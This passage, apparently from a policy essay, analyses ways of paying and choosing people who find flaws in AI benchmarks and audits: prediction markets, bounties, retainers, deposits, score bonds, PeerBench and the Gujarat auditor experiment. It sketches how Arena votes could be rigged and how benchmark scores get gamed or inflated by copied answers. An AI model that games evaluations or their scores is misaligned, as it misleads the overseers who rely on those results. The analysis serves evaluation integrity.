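If the trader reports the flaw and bets against X, the $1,000 buys 5,000 contracts, which pay $5,000 if Arena corrects the ranking in time. If the chance of that is 10%, the bet loses $500 on average. If the trader says nothing and bets on X, the $1,000 buys 1,250 contracts. Even with a 5% chance that someone else gets the flaw corrected, this gains about $188 on average. Reporting is more profitable only if it has more than about a 24% chance of leading to a timely correction.

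These prediction market contracts usually last a month or less, whereas Scale AI took about eight months to repair SWE-Bench Pro. Someone who accurately reports a flaw could easily lose the bet because the correction comes after the contract ends.

The trader could also cast dishonest votes to make the ranking more wrong. On Arena's scale, a model that is $d$ points ahead of another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

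$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,528. The 11-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 51.6%. If a model had 10,000 votes and won half of them against equally strong opponents, about 330 extra wins would raise it by 11 points. This is a simplified estimate, but it suggests that a few hundred dishonest votes could matter in a close race.

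Arena's design makes rigging votes harder. The models are anonymous, so a cheat has to wait for the right one to appear and recognise it from its answers. If Arena chose evenly among 100 models, each would appear in only 2% of comparisons, so casting 330 votes on one model would take about 16,500 comparisons. That much activity gives the operator a chance to notice.

Swapping two of Google's models also wouldn't have affected a bet on the company. Google held the top three places that day, so someone rigging votes to win a bet on Polymarket would have had to lift a competitor above all three. The rewards are limited too, since the April market on Accrue had a volume of only $67,000. A developer can advertise a high rank, so it has much more to gain from dishonest votes than most traders do.

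People who work for a developer can profit more safely, because they may know things other traders don't. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025) describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by correctly betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. The article doesn't establish that the account holders were insiders. It also reports that more companies were extending their insider-trading rules to prediction markets.

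That bet was on a release date, but similar knowledge would also help someone bet on the leaderboard, since companies that test unreleased models privately on Arena may know roughly where those models will rank. Insider bets can make a market's forecast of the ranking more accurate without making the ranking a better measure of ability.

### Contracts that pay on an audit

A prediction market could reward people who find flaws if its contracts paid on the result of a later audit instead of the leaderboard. For example, when OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, a market could have offered a contract on the share of its tasks that an audit in July would find broken. The independent auditor who reviewed 100 tasks that month could have bought the contract and published the evidence. Scale AI's failure to respond wouldn't have affected the payout, which would have depended on the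 July audit.

The payout could depend on the auditing method. In OpenAI's July audit, 27.4% of the public tasks were classified as broken under one method and 34.1% under another, so a contract that paid $1 if the share was above 30% would have paid only under the second. A contract that paid one cent per percentage point would have been less sensitive, paying about 27 or 34 cents. Either contract should fix the auditing method in advance, including what counts as broken and how many people must agree.

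Another problem is that few people would want to bet against somebody who has already checked the tasks. A sponsor could solve this by paying for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. Under a standard design called the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price of a $1 contract from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and turns out to be right, gains

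$$b\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

where the sponsor chooses $b$ to set the size of the market. With $b$ at $5,000 and an opening price of 50 cents, a finder who pushed the price up to 80 cents would gain about $2,350 if the audit agreed. The sponsor could lose no more than $3,466, however many people traded. But the finder would have to put up about $4,580 and wait months for the audit, and would lose all of it if the audit disagreed. A contract like this frees finders from the benchmark's owner but still favours those with money to spare.

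The auditor would need to be free from influence by the traders and the benchmark's owner. OpenAI would have been a poor choice for SWE-Bench Pro, because the test ranks OpenAI's models against those of its competitors. It might be better for the exchange to hire engineers who are barred from trading, give them a random sample of tasks and publish their reasons for each verdict. If five engineers each spent half an hour on each of 100 tasks, at $100 an hour, the audit would cost $25,000. That is about 0.6% of what people traded on Polymarket's top-model market in October, although a market on broken test questions would probably attract less money.

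The engineers could tell whether a test rejects correct work or whether a model copied an answer. They would find it much harder to decide whether a benchmark measures the right skill, and traders would then be betting on the engineers' opinions as much as on the benchmark.

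## How to pay the finder: prizes, retainers, bonuses and deposits

Most people who look for flaws have no money to bet on their findings, so they depend on a sponsor. How the sponsor pays affects which flaws they look for and how long they keep looking.

The participation condition needs one more term to cover the options. Let $F$ be a fee that the finder gets for the work even if it turns up nothing. A search is then worthwhile if

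$$F + f \cdot a \cdot (1-d) \cdot R + B > c + L$$

A pure bounty has no fee, so $F$ is zero. A pure retainer has no award, so $R$ is zero.

| Way of paying | What it changes | Who bears the cost of an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Award for each valid flaw | Raises $R$ | Finder |
| Fee for time | Raises $F$ | Sponsor |
| Base fee plus bonus | Raises $F$ and $R$ | Both |
| Award shared among finders | Softens the effect of $d$ | Finder |
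| Commitment for several years | Guarantees $F$ in advance | Sponsor |
| Refundable deposit | Adds a cost to rejected reports | Finder |

### A bounty and a retainer on the same budget

A sponsor who pays per valid flaw pays nothing for a search that finds none, so finders avoid searches that are likely to be long and unsuccessful. Paying for time solves this, but the sponsor can't easily tell how hard a team is working, and a team that finds two flaws in December has a reason to save one for next year.

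Suppose a sponsor has $240,000 to spend on one evaluation for a year (all numbers here are invented). The sponsor could run a bounty, setting aside $60,000 for triage and using the rest to pay for 18 new valid flaws at $10,000 each. At four hours per report and $100 an hour, the triage money would cover 150 reports. Alternatively, the sponsor could hire two people for 48 weeks at $2,400 a week each, which would cost $230,400 and leave $9,600 for computing.

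Now consider a flaw that takes 12 weeks of one person's time to look for, at a cost of $28,800. Let the chance of finding it be 0.4, the chance of acceptance 0.8 and the chance of a duplicate 0.1. The expected award is

$$0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times \$10{,}000 = \$2{,}880$$

A freelancer would lose about $25,900 on an average search and would need an award of $100,000 to break even. The hired team could make eight such searches in the year and would average 2.3 new, accepted flaws, which also works out at $100,000 per flaw. The retainer is therefore no cheaper on average. Its advantage is that the sponsor can afford to wait for a success, while a freelancer would have to spend 12 weeks on a search with a 71% chance of earning nothing.

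| Kind of flaw | Bounty | Retained team |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to find and easy to prove | Finds most, with many duplicates | Finds some, at a high price |
| Takes months to find | Misses most | Finds two or three a year |
| Needs an unusual skill | Finds it if any outsider has the skill | Misses it if the team lacks the skill |
| Visible only in private code or data | Misses it | Can find it under a confidentiality agreement |
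| Hard to prove, such as a test of the wrong skill | Misses most, because rejection is likely | Can report it without losing pay |

The two methods miss such different flaws that a sponsor who can afford both should probably use both. A bounty makes more sense if the budget is too small to hire anyone for long.

### ERROR: a base fee plus a bonus

A programme at the University of Bern called ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays reviewers a fee and a bonus to look for errors in influential scientific papers, mostly in psychology. Under the terms given in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,150) for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the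 reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

A supervisor assesses each report, and the authors can reply. The programme then recommends anything from small corrections to retraction of the paper, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

Jan Wessel, whose paper was the first that ERROR reviewed, thought the $1,000 base fee might persuade a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year to take on a review. That is about four and a half days' pay at that salary. The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, was aiming to pay evaluators a simpler fee averaging $450, according to a comment on *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

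The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes the first review, which appeared in May 2024. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University checked a tenth of the studies that Wessel's paper had surveyed. He found a coding mistake in a figure, some missing studies and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones. The programme had paid for a careful search, but the decision to correct the paper lay with the journal's editor, who was outside the programme. After Wessel reported the errors, the editor decided that they did not warrant a correction.

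By July 2025, about a year and a half after it began, ERROR had published only four of a planned 100 reviews. Malte Elson, one of the programme's leaders, reported in *The ERROR project* that one of the four had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. With so few papers reviewed, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The sample is also unrepresentative, because ERROR reviews a paper only with its authors' consent, and authors who doubt their own work are probably less likely to agree.

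Getting that consent was the biggest obstacle. By August 2024 ERROR had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review for only 17. Most didn't answer, some had lost their data, and others said they couldn't legally share it. An award of 500 francs did little to change this. A public benchmark would be easier to review because anyone can download its tasks without asking, but reviewing a private test set would still require consent.

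Reviewers were hard to find too, because they need strong technical skills and no conflict of interest with the authors. According to Nature, those who qualify are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who could harm their careers by criticising senior colleagues. The University of Bern's *ERROR* describes error detection as work with "little to gain and much to lose". A fee can cover a reviewer's time, $c$, but may be much too small to cover the career risk, $L$. If a review carried even a 5% risk of losing a job paying $58,000 a year, the expected loss would be $2,900 in the first year alone. Ian Hussey, another of ERROR's leaders, has started a master's course on error detection to train more reviewers. This should help with the shortage of skills but not with the career risk.

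The budget is also tight. ERROR has 250,000 francs for 100 papers, or 2,500 francs each. A paper with no serious errors can cost 1,500 francs in fees, which leaves an average of 1,000 for bonuses and all other expenses. It is not yet clear whether the money is well spent, and *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, lists estimating the benefits and costs as one of the programme's two main goals.

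### Sharing an award among several finders

Paying only the first finder is simple, but it encourages people to submit reports before checking them properly. The Zero Day Initiative uses this rule in its 2026 hacking contest, where the first contestant to break into a target wins the prize for it.

Code4rena runs contests in which many people examine the same blockchain software, and it splits the award instead. Under the rules in Code4rena's *Awarding*, each of $n$ people who report the same high-risk flaw gets

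$$\frac{10 \times 0.85^{\,n-1}}{n}$$

points, and Code4rena divides the prize pool in proportion to points. A sole finder gets 10 points, two finders get 4.25 each and five get about 1.04 each. There is also a 30% bonus for the report that Code4rena chooses to publish.

The total falls as more people report the flaw, so two finders share 8.5 points and five share 5.2. In one of Code4rena's examples, the only person to find one flaw got about $4,799, while the 19 people who found another got about $201 between them, some with only partial credit. Sharing therefore helps when two or three people finish close together, but pays almost nothing for a flaw that everyone can find.

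The steep reduction is meant to stop one person from reporting the same flaw under several names. But *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) showed that someone with extra accounts can still sometimes gain at the expense of others who found the flaw. Platforms such as HackenProof use 0.9 in place of Code4rena's 0.85, and this gentler reduction leaves more room for such gains. Neither formula is safe unless the platform also checks people's identities.

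Contests between AI agents may need a different balance, because agents built on the same model are likely to find the same flaws. Nethermind, which runs such contests, awards 16 points for a high-severity finding, minus one for each duplicate, with a minimum of 4. The score doesn't depend on which agent was first.

A permanent bounty has no closing date, so splitting it among people who report the same flaw would require a fixed window, perhaps a week after the first report. Finders wouldn't know their shares until the window closed, and the first finder would have to wait until then to be paid in full.

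### Funding that survives a bad year

If a sponsor can cancel a retainer after a few months without findings, the team has nearly as much reason to avoid long searches as it would under a bounty. Hedge funds recovered better from a bad year when investors couldn't withdraw quickly. ERROR has similar protection because its budget is fixed from February 2024 to January 2028. If its funding had depended on results after 18 months, four reviews out of 100 might have ended the programme.

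A sponsor who promises not to cancel must keep paying even if the team is bad. In the illustrative budget above, the team has about a 7% chance of going a year without finding a new, accepted flaw. A team half as likely to find each flaw has a 29% chance. A sponsor who was 80% confident that it had hired the better team should be only about 48% confident after one such year. Cancelling then would be understandable, but about half the time the sponsor would be firing the better team.

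The sponsor could wait another year for more evidence, but testing the team directly would be quicker. The sponsor could hide some known flaws in a private copy of the evaluation and see how many the team finds. It could also read the team's records of what it searched and why. If the team does well on both and still finds nothing new, the sponsor has some reason to think the evaluation is sound.

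A reasonable contract might therefore guarantee two or three years of pay and end early only if the team fails such a test. A sponsor worried that the team would save up its findings could require it to report each flaw within a few days of confirming it.

### Deposits on reports

A higher award attracts good finders, but it also attracts people who send in guesses. A deposit makes guessing more expensive, because the finder pays it with each report and gets it back only if the report is valid.

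Let $R$ be the award, $D$ the deposit, $c$ the other costs of submitting the report and $q$ the chance that it is valid. The finder gains $R$ with probability $q$ and loses $D$ with probability $1-q$, so submitting pays only if

$$qR - (1-q)D - c > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{D+c}{R+D}$$

With $R$ at $1,000, $D$ at $50 and $c$ at zero, a report is worth submitting only if it has at least a 4.8% chance of being valid. Without the deposit, any chance above zero would be enough. If each of curl's false reports had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 award, a deposit of just over $10 would have made them lose money on average.

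Three organisations that pay people to find flaws in blockchain software also charge them to submit reports, each in a different way. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital currency (about $25). Code4rena returns it if the report is valid, even if the sponsor decides not to fix the flaw, and keeps it if the report is invalid or spam. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example deposit, which the finder loses only for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, deliberate exaggeration or repeated abuse. The Ethereum Foundation charges a small non-refundable fee.

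The table compares the three rules, using the same $1,000 award and $50 payment for each.

| Rule | Lowest chance of validity at which submitting pays | Average cost per report to a finder who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for valid reports | 4.8% | $5 |
| No refunds | 5% | $50 |
| Refund for all honest reports | About 0% if honest, 4.8% for spam | $0 |

The refund matters a lot to a careful finder and hardly at all to someone sending guesses. Cantina's rule is the best for honest finders, but it also creates the most work, because Cantina has to judge the finder's honesty and effort as well as the report. Treating AI-generated text as a sign of low effort may already be outdated, since nearly all of curl's recent good reports involved AI.

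If the recipient keeps the deposits, it has a reason to reject valid reports. The Ethereum Foundation avoids this by having finders "burn" (destroy) the fee. At Code4rena, finders can appeal, and with the sponsor's permission the platform appoints judges whose decision is final. But Code4rena also closes any report the sponsor hasn't answered within 14 days, so a finder can still lose out because a sponsor is slow.

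Deposits do not cover the cost of triage. Four hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $400, eight times the deposit in the example. Deposits also do not guarantee a manageable number of reports. The Ethereum Foundation charges a fee but still warns finders to expect a wait of several days because of a large increase in reports.

### Whom deposits keep out

A $50 deposit is a large sum for a student in a poor country, though a small one for a security firm. Someone with ten findings would need $500 and might not get it back for weeks. Even Code4rena's $25 deposit requires a cryptocurrency wallet and extra currency for transaction fees, which is little trouble for people who work on blockchains but would put off many academics.

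Larger awards need larger deposits to have the same effect. To keep the threshold at 4.8% with a $100,000 award, the deposit would have to be $5,000. Many of the freelancers the award is meant to attract couldn't pay that.

Deposits make even less sense when there is no award. If $R$ is zero, a finder who gains nothing else from reporting can at best get the deposit back, and loses it if the maintainer wrongly rejects the report. Most people who report benchmark flaws are unpaid, so a maintainer who asked them for deposits would probably just get fewer good reports.

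A reputation gate is an alternative that costs finders no money. The recipient could read reports from people with a good record first and limit newcomers to one open report at a time. This protects the recipient's time but favours established finders. The first public warning about SWE-Bench Pro came from an individual auditor, and a gate might have delayed such a report even further. Gates also require identity checks, because otherwise a banned user can open a new account.

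A program would exclude fewer people if it let newcomers choose between paying a deposit and waiting in a slower queue, and required neither once they had submitted one or two valid reports.

### Bonds on published scores

Just as deposits make finders pay for bad reports, a bond would make developers pay for bad scores. A developer who published a score would leave money with a third party for a fixed period, such as a year. Anyone who showed that the score was wrong by more than an agreed margin would get the money. Otherwise, it would go back to the developer.

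A finder could then profit from proving that a score was too high, without needing capital or having to persuade investors. The developer would also have a reason to check its results before publishing them.

The bond would have to be large to deter deliberate gaming. Suppose an inflated score is worth $G$ to a developer if nobody refutes it and nothing if somebody does, and let $r$ be the chance of a refutation. Gaming stops being profitable once the bond $K$ satisfies

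$$K > \frac{1-r}{r}\,G$$

If $r$ is 0.2, the bond must be more than four times the gain, so a score worth $1 million would need a bond of more than $4 million. A large developer could afford this, but a start-up couldn't. If the bond attracted enough finders to raise $r$ to 0.5, a bond of just over $1 million would be enough.

The terms would also have to separate the developer's mistakes from flaws in the benchmark. The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro affected every developer's score, so taking all their bonds would have been unfair. A developer should be liable only for things it can control or check, such as the number of attempts, the settings and whether the model copied answers. The benchmark's maintainer could post a separate, smaller bond on the tasks.

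The closest precedent for a bond on an AI score is very small. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan, one of ERROR's leaders, set aside €2,500 for people who find errors in his own scientific papers. He pays €400 for a coding error that changes the main conclusion in a paper's abstract, €50 for one that changes a number but no conclusion, and a beer for a typo. He keeps some awards low partly because those errors are hard to define objectively and he doesn't want to haggle. But he judges the reports himself and can change the terms at any time. A bond on an AI score would need an outside judge because much more money would be at stake.

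### PeerBench: testers who risk their own money

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) proposes putting the testers' money at risk as well. It argues that AI evaluation should work like a supervised exam, with secret questions and the same conditions for everyone. Its prototype, PeerBench, would replace a benchmark's single maintainer with a network of testers, called validators, who verify their identities and deposit money they can lose for misconduct.

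A PeerBench round lasts about a month. Each validator writes private test questions and publishes a digital fingerprint of them, which reveals nothing about the questions but would expose any later change. The validator then tests every model registered for the questions' subject and scores the answers. A public source of random numbers determines which questions are released immediately, and other validators rerun those to check the results. At the end of the round, all the questions become public and PeerBench never uses them again.

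Validators also rate the quality of each other's tests. A model's final score is its average across all the tests, with more weight on the highly rated ones. Each validator has one reputation for writing tests and another for reviewing them, and validators whose reputations fall too low lose their place and their deposit.

This design would prevent several problems with ordinary benchmarks. Only models released before the questions existed can take part, so none of them can have trained on the questions. Developers must choose their subjects in advance, which stops them from publishing only their best results. Outsiders can also look for mistakes in old questions once they are released, though only after the scores have come out.

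PeerBench's weak point is that it could penalize reviewers for finding flaws that others miss, because a reviewer's reputation would depend on how close their ratings are to each test's final rating. Suppose five reviewers with equal weight rate a test out of 10. Four miss a serious flaw and give it 8, while the fifth sees the flaw and gives it 2. The final rating is 6.8, so the four are off by 1.2 points, and the fifth, who was right, loses the most reputation for being off by 4.8. Traders face the same problem when a price won't move until others notice what they have noticed. PeerBench could reduce the problem by restoring the reviewer's reputation and adding a cash award if later checks confirmed the flaw.

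Wohnig and colleagues leave a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work. They would also like to reuse some questions, because good ones are hard to write. They suggest charging developers modest fees and using public money to help academics take part. But PeerBench mainly punishes misconduct, and unless validators also earn something for careful work, many may decide that the deposit isn't worth risking.

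### Trivial and planted flaws

Paying for flaws can attract trivial submissions, but sponsors can mostly prevent this by paying according to severity and capping rewards for minor flaws. Arslan limits each person to five paid items and three beers. Code4rena's permanent bounties normally accept only high-risk and critical flaws and require working code that demonstrates them. The drawback of strict limits is that many small mistakes can together make a score misleading, even when none of them would earn an award alone.

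Planted flaws are a more serious worry. A reader of Gelman's blog asked whether an author could make a mistake on purpose, tip off a friend and split the award. ERROR's leaders replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose reviewers. ERROR also reviews only influential papers, so an author who planted an error would have to hope that the paper became well known, and the reward would be only a few thousand francs.

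That protection would be weaker for AI benchmarks, which can become influential within months and often rely on contractors to write the tasks. Suppose a maintainer pays a contractor $200 to write a task and offers $500 to anyone who finds a flaw in it. The contractor could plant a flaw, have a friend report it, and share the $500. Even if the maintainer took back the $200 fee, the two would have $300 more than the contractor would have earned for an honest task.

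The maintainer could bar contractors and their colleagues from claiming awards, but friends who claim for them would be hard to trace. It would be safer to keep the award for a flaw in a single task below the fee that the task's writer would lose. Large awards could go to flaws in the benchmark's basic design, which a task writer usually can't plant. BenchJack's results suggest that these flaws also do the most damage.

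### When publishing a flaw helps people cheat

Publishing a flaw can teach developers how to game a test that is still in use. But secrecy prevents this only if the flaw is hard to find, and tools like BenchJack can already find many flaws automatically. Keeping a flaw secret could therefore leave only honest readers unaware of it.

A sponsor could pay half the award when it confirms a flaw and the other half when the details become public, either after a repair or after 90 days. The deadline would stop a maintainer from keeping an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely. Until then, the maintainer could warn readers that some scores are unreliable without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

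PeerBench's rule of publishing questions only after retiring them works well for mistakes in individual questions. Wohnig and colleagues would also let developers practise on the retired questions but base official scores on new ones. But a flaw in a benchmark's design can reappear in the next benchmark, as it did in SWE-Bench Pro. A sponsor could reasonably pay extra for a test for such flaws that other maintainers can run on their benchmarks before release.

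## Who should fund and choose the examiner

A sponsor decides which flaws are worth paying for, and some sponsors would rather not hear about the worst ones. A developer that hires its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. Suppose five honest firms would rate the same system's risk differently, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that knows how each firm tends to rate and hires the most lenient will get a risk rating about 12 points below the average of all such firms.

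The White House and several large AI companies announced an accord on 29 September 2026 that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict qualifications. Still, without those definitions, two developers could both keep this promise with assessments of very different quality.

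### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure emissions in three seasons and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

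Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
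- Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some of the other plants, whose auditors did not know this might happen.

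| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit for airborne particles | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

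Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% are capped.

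The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was above ten times the limit. Accurate reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected a severe penalty.

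Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also warned that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

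The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long, expensive experiment to learn that randomly assigned auditors are more honest than ones chosen by the firms they audit. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. This is a fair criticism of the comparison but doesn't undermine the result, and the blogger accepted that the study helped overcome resistance to reform. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state. Plants still pay for the audit, at a fixed cost, but software now picks the auditor, so neither plants nor officials can choose one likely to write a favorable report.

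### What would carry over to AI

The flat fee would be the easiest part to copy. A central fund could pay an evaluator the same amount whatever it found, even if only one firm could do the evaluation.

Random assignment is harder because it needs several evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, by contrast, describes AI auditing as a profession that doesn't yet exist. Conflicts of interest shrink the supply further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced models own shares in the companies that build them. If six firms had the skills, but two had advised the developer and a third employed its shareholders, only three would be eligible.

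A draw among three firms would still stop the developer from choosing its evaluator. A yearly draw would waste effort, however, because an evaluator may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated audits. A three-year term would also give the evaluator secure funding, as a long retainer does.

Surprise re-checks depend on there being a true value to measure. Some AI tests have one, and they are easier to re-check than factory emissions in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Suppose an evaluator tries an attack 200 times and a re-checker repeats the test. If the attack's true success rate is 20%, the two results will typically differ by about 4 percentage points by chance. The re-check would expose an evaluator who reported 5%, but not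 one who reported 15%. Catching the smaller understatement would take far more attempts.

Many important conclusions can't be re-checked in this way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. When METR and Anthropic's staff were unsure how to interpret the same evidence about research speed-ups, a third opinion would not have shown who was right. In such cases, an accuracy bonus would do harm by rewarding evaluators for agreeing with one another.

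The small number of developers is a problem too. If there were eight developers, each audited once a year, and a regulator gave each audit a 20% chance of a complete re-check, it would re-check no audits in about one year out of six. It would do better to repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. For the tests it doesn't repeat, it could check evaluators with planted defects, as a sponsor might check a retained team. Planted defects show only whether an evaluator can find defects of that kind.

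### Five possible payers

The party that pays needn't be the party that chooses, but a payer's motives still affect how much testing happens and for how long.

| Payer | What it gains from accurate results | How long it would keep paying | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, through a levy | Proof that rivals face the same scrutiny | As long as the law requires it | AI Safety Fund, a voluntary pool: over $10 million at its launch in 2023 |
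| Governments | Fewer accidents and better purchasing | Until priorities or ministers change | UK AI Security Institute: £100 million at the start |
| Philanthropists | Progress on a cause they care about | Until the donor's interests change | The $10 million METR received through RAND |
| Insurers | Fewer claims and better-priced policies | As long as they sell the cover | AIUC: $15 million from investors in 2025 |
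| Buyers | Better choices between products | As long as they need to choose | Companies' private tests, with budgets that are rarely public |

The sums measure different things: the British figure started an entire institute, and AIUC's investors financed a whole company.

Under a levy, developers can't cut off an evaluator's funding after a harsh report. The levy needn't be large. If the developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, raising $20 million a year would take 0.02% of it. Developers would still have reason as a group to lobby for a small budget, so the amount should be fixed for several years at a time. A voluntary pool gives much less protection. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with help from philanthropists, and any of them could decline to give again.

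Governments can test for dangers that are too sensitive for most private firms to handle, and they can compel access. They can also buy evaluations through tenders. In 2025, the European Commission ran one worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. But competition on price can drive the fee below the cost of the work, as it did in Gujarat. A government would do better to fix the price and have bidders compete on quality.

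Governments have conflicts of interest too. A ministry may want a national company to look good, or may reject an evaluator for political reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics in Washington have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. Such ties are worth disclosing, but a government that could exclude anyone it distrusted might end up with evaluators who agreed with it.

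Philanthropists can afford projects that produce nothing for years, and can pay people to criticise both companies and governments. But the field has few large donors, and they can also have conflicts of interest, as METR's grant showed. Philanthropy seems best suited to starting new kinds of testing and answering questions nobody else wants to pay for, such as whether a popular benchmark measures the right skill.

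Insurers lose money if an assessment is too lenient. If a policy covers $10 million of damage, and a better test would let the insurer reduce the annual chance of a claim from 3% to 2%, the test is worth $100,000 a year to the insurer. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, also certifies them, and Desai describes a joint service with the American accountants' body that includes new tests every quarter. But insurers care only about losses they cover. An inflated benchmark score rarely leads to a claim, and a catastrophe might exceed anything an insurer could pay.

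Buyers have the most direct interest in accurate scores. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake, as you would expect if payment influenced its judgement. But an examiner who sells results to buyers must withhold them from everyone else, so the public score could stay wrong while subscribers used a better one.

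A compulsory levy looks like the most dependable way to fund routine audits, with someone other than the developers choosing the evaluator. The other funders could pay for work that a levy probably wouldn't cover.

### Money for repairs

None of this corrects a benchmark unless somebody also pays to repair it. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took perhaps $40,000 worth of engineers' work. If running older models on the repaired version cost another $30,000, and ten developers each gained $20,000 from having sound scores, the repair would be worth $200,000 to them together, but no single developer would pay the full $70,000. A levy of $7,000 each would cover the cost and leave each developer $13,000 better off.

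Even ten such repairs a year would cost $700,000, which is small compared with the other budgets here, so the main difficulty is getting somebody to take responsibility for the repairs. A funder of a new benchmark could set aside money for upkeep in the same grant and pay it to the maintainer as a yearly fee. Paying per repair would be riskier, because a maintainer could earn more by fixing trivial faults or by releasing a careless first version.

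The maintainer should take on duties in return for the fee. It could publish a list of open reports and answer each within, say, 30 days. It should also save every model's full output so that it can re-score old runs cheaply, as Artificial Analysis did with Terminal-Bench. The grant should cover new runs when a repair changes the instructions.

Funding for examining a benchmark should also have an end date. Once leading models score as high on a benchmark as they do on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, a funder would usually do better to pay for a replacement than for more examination.

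### What state laws require

By late 2026, three American states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models. They mostly apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
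| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The California and New York dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The comparison of audits and whistleblower protection comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In these laws, a framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

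In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor, as the polluting plants did before the experiment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other, prohibits payment that depends on the results, and requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

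The Act doesn't provide for random assignment, a fixed fee or re-checks. A developer can't pay more for a good report, but the Act doesn't stop it from hiring another auditor after a bad one. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

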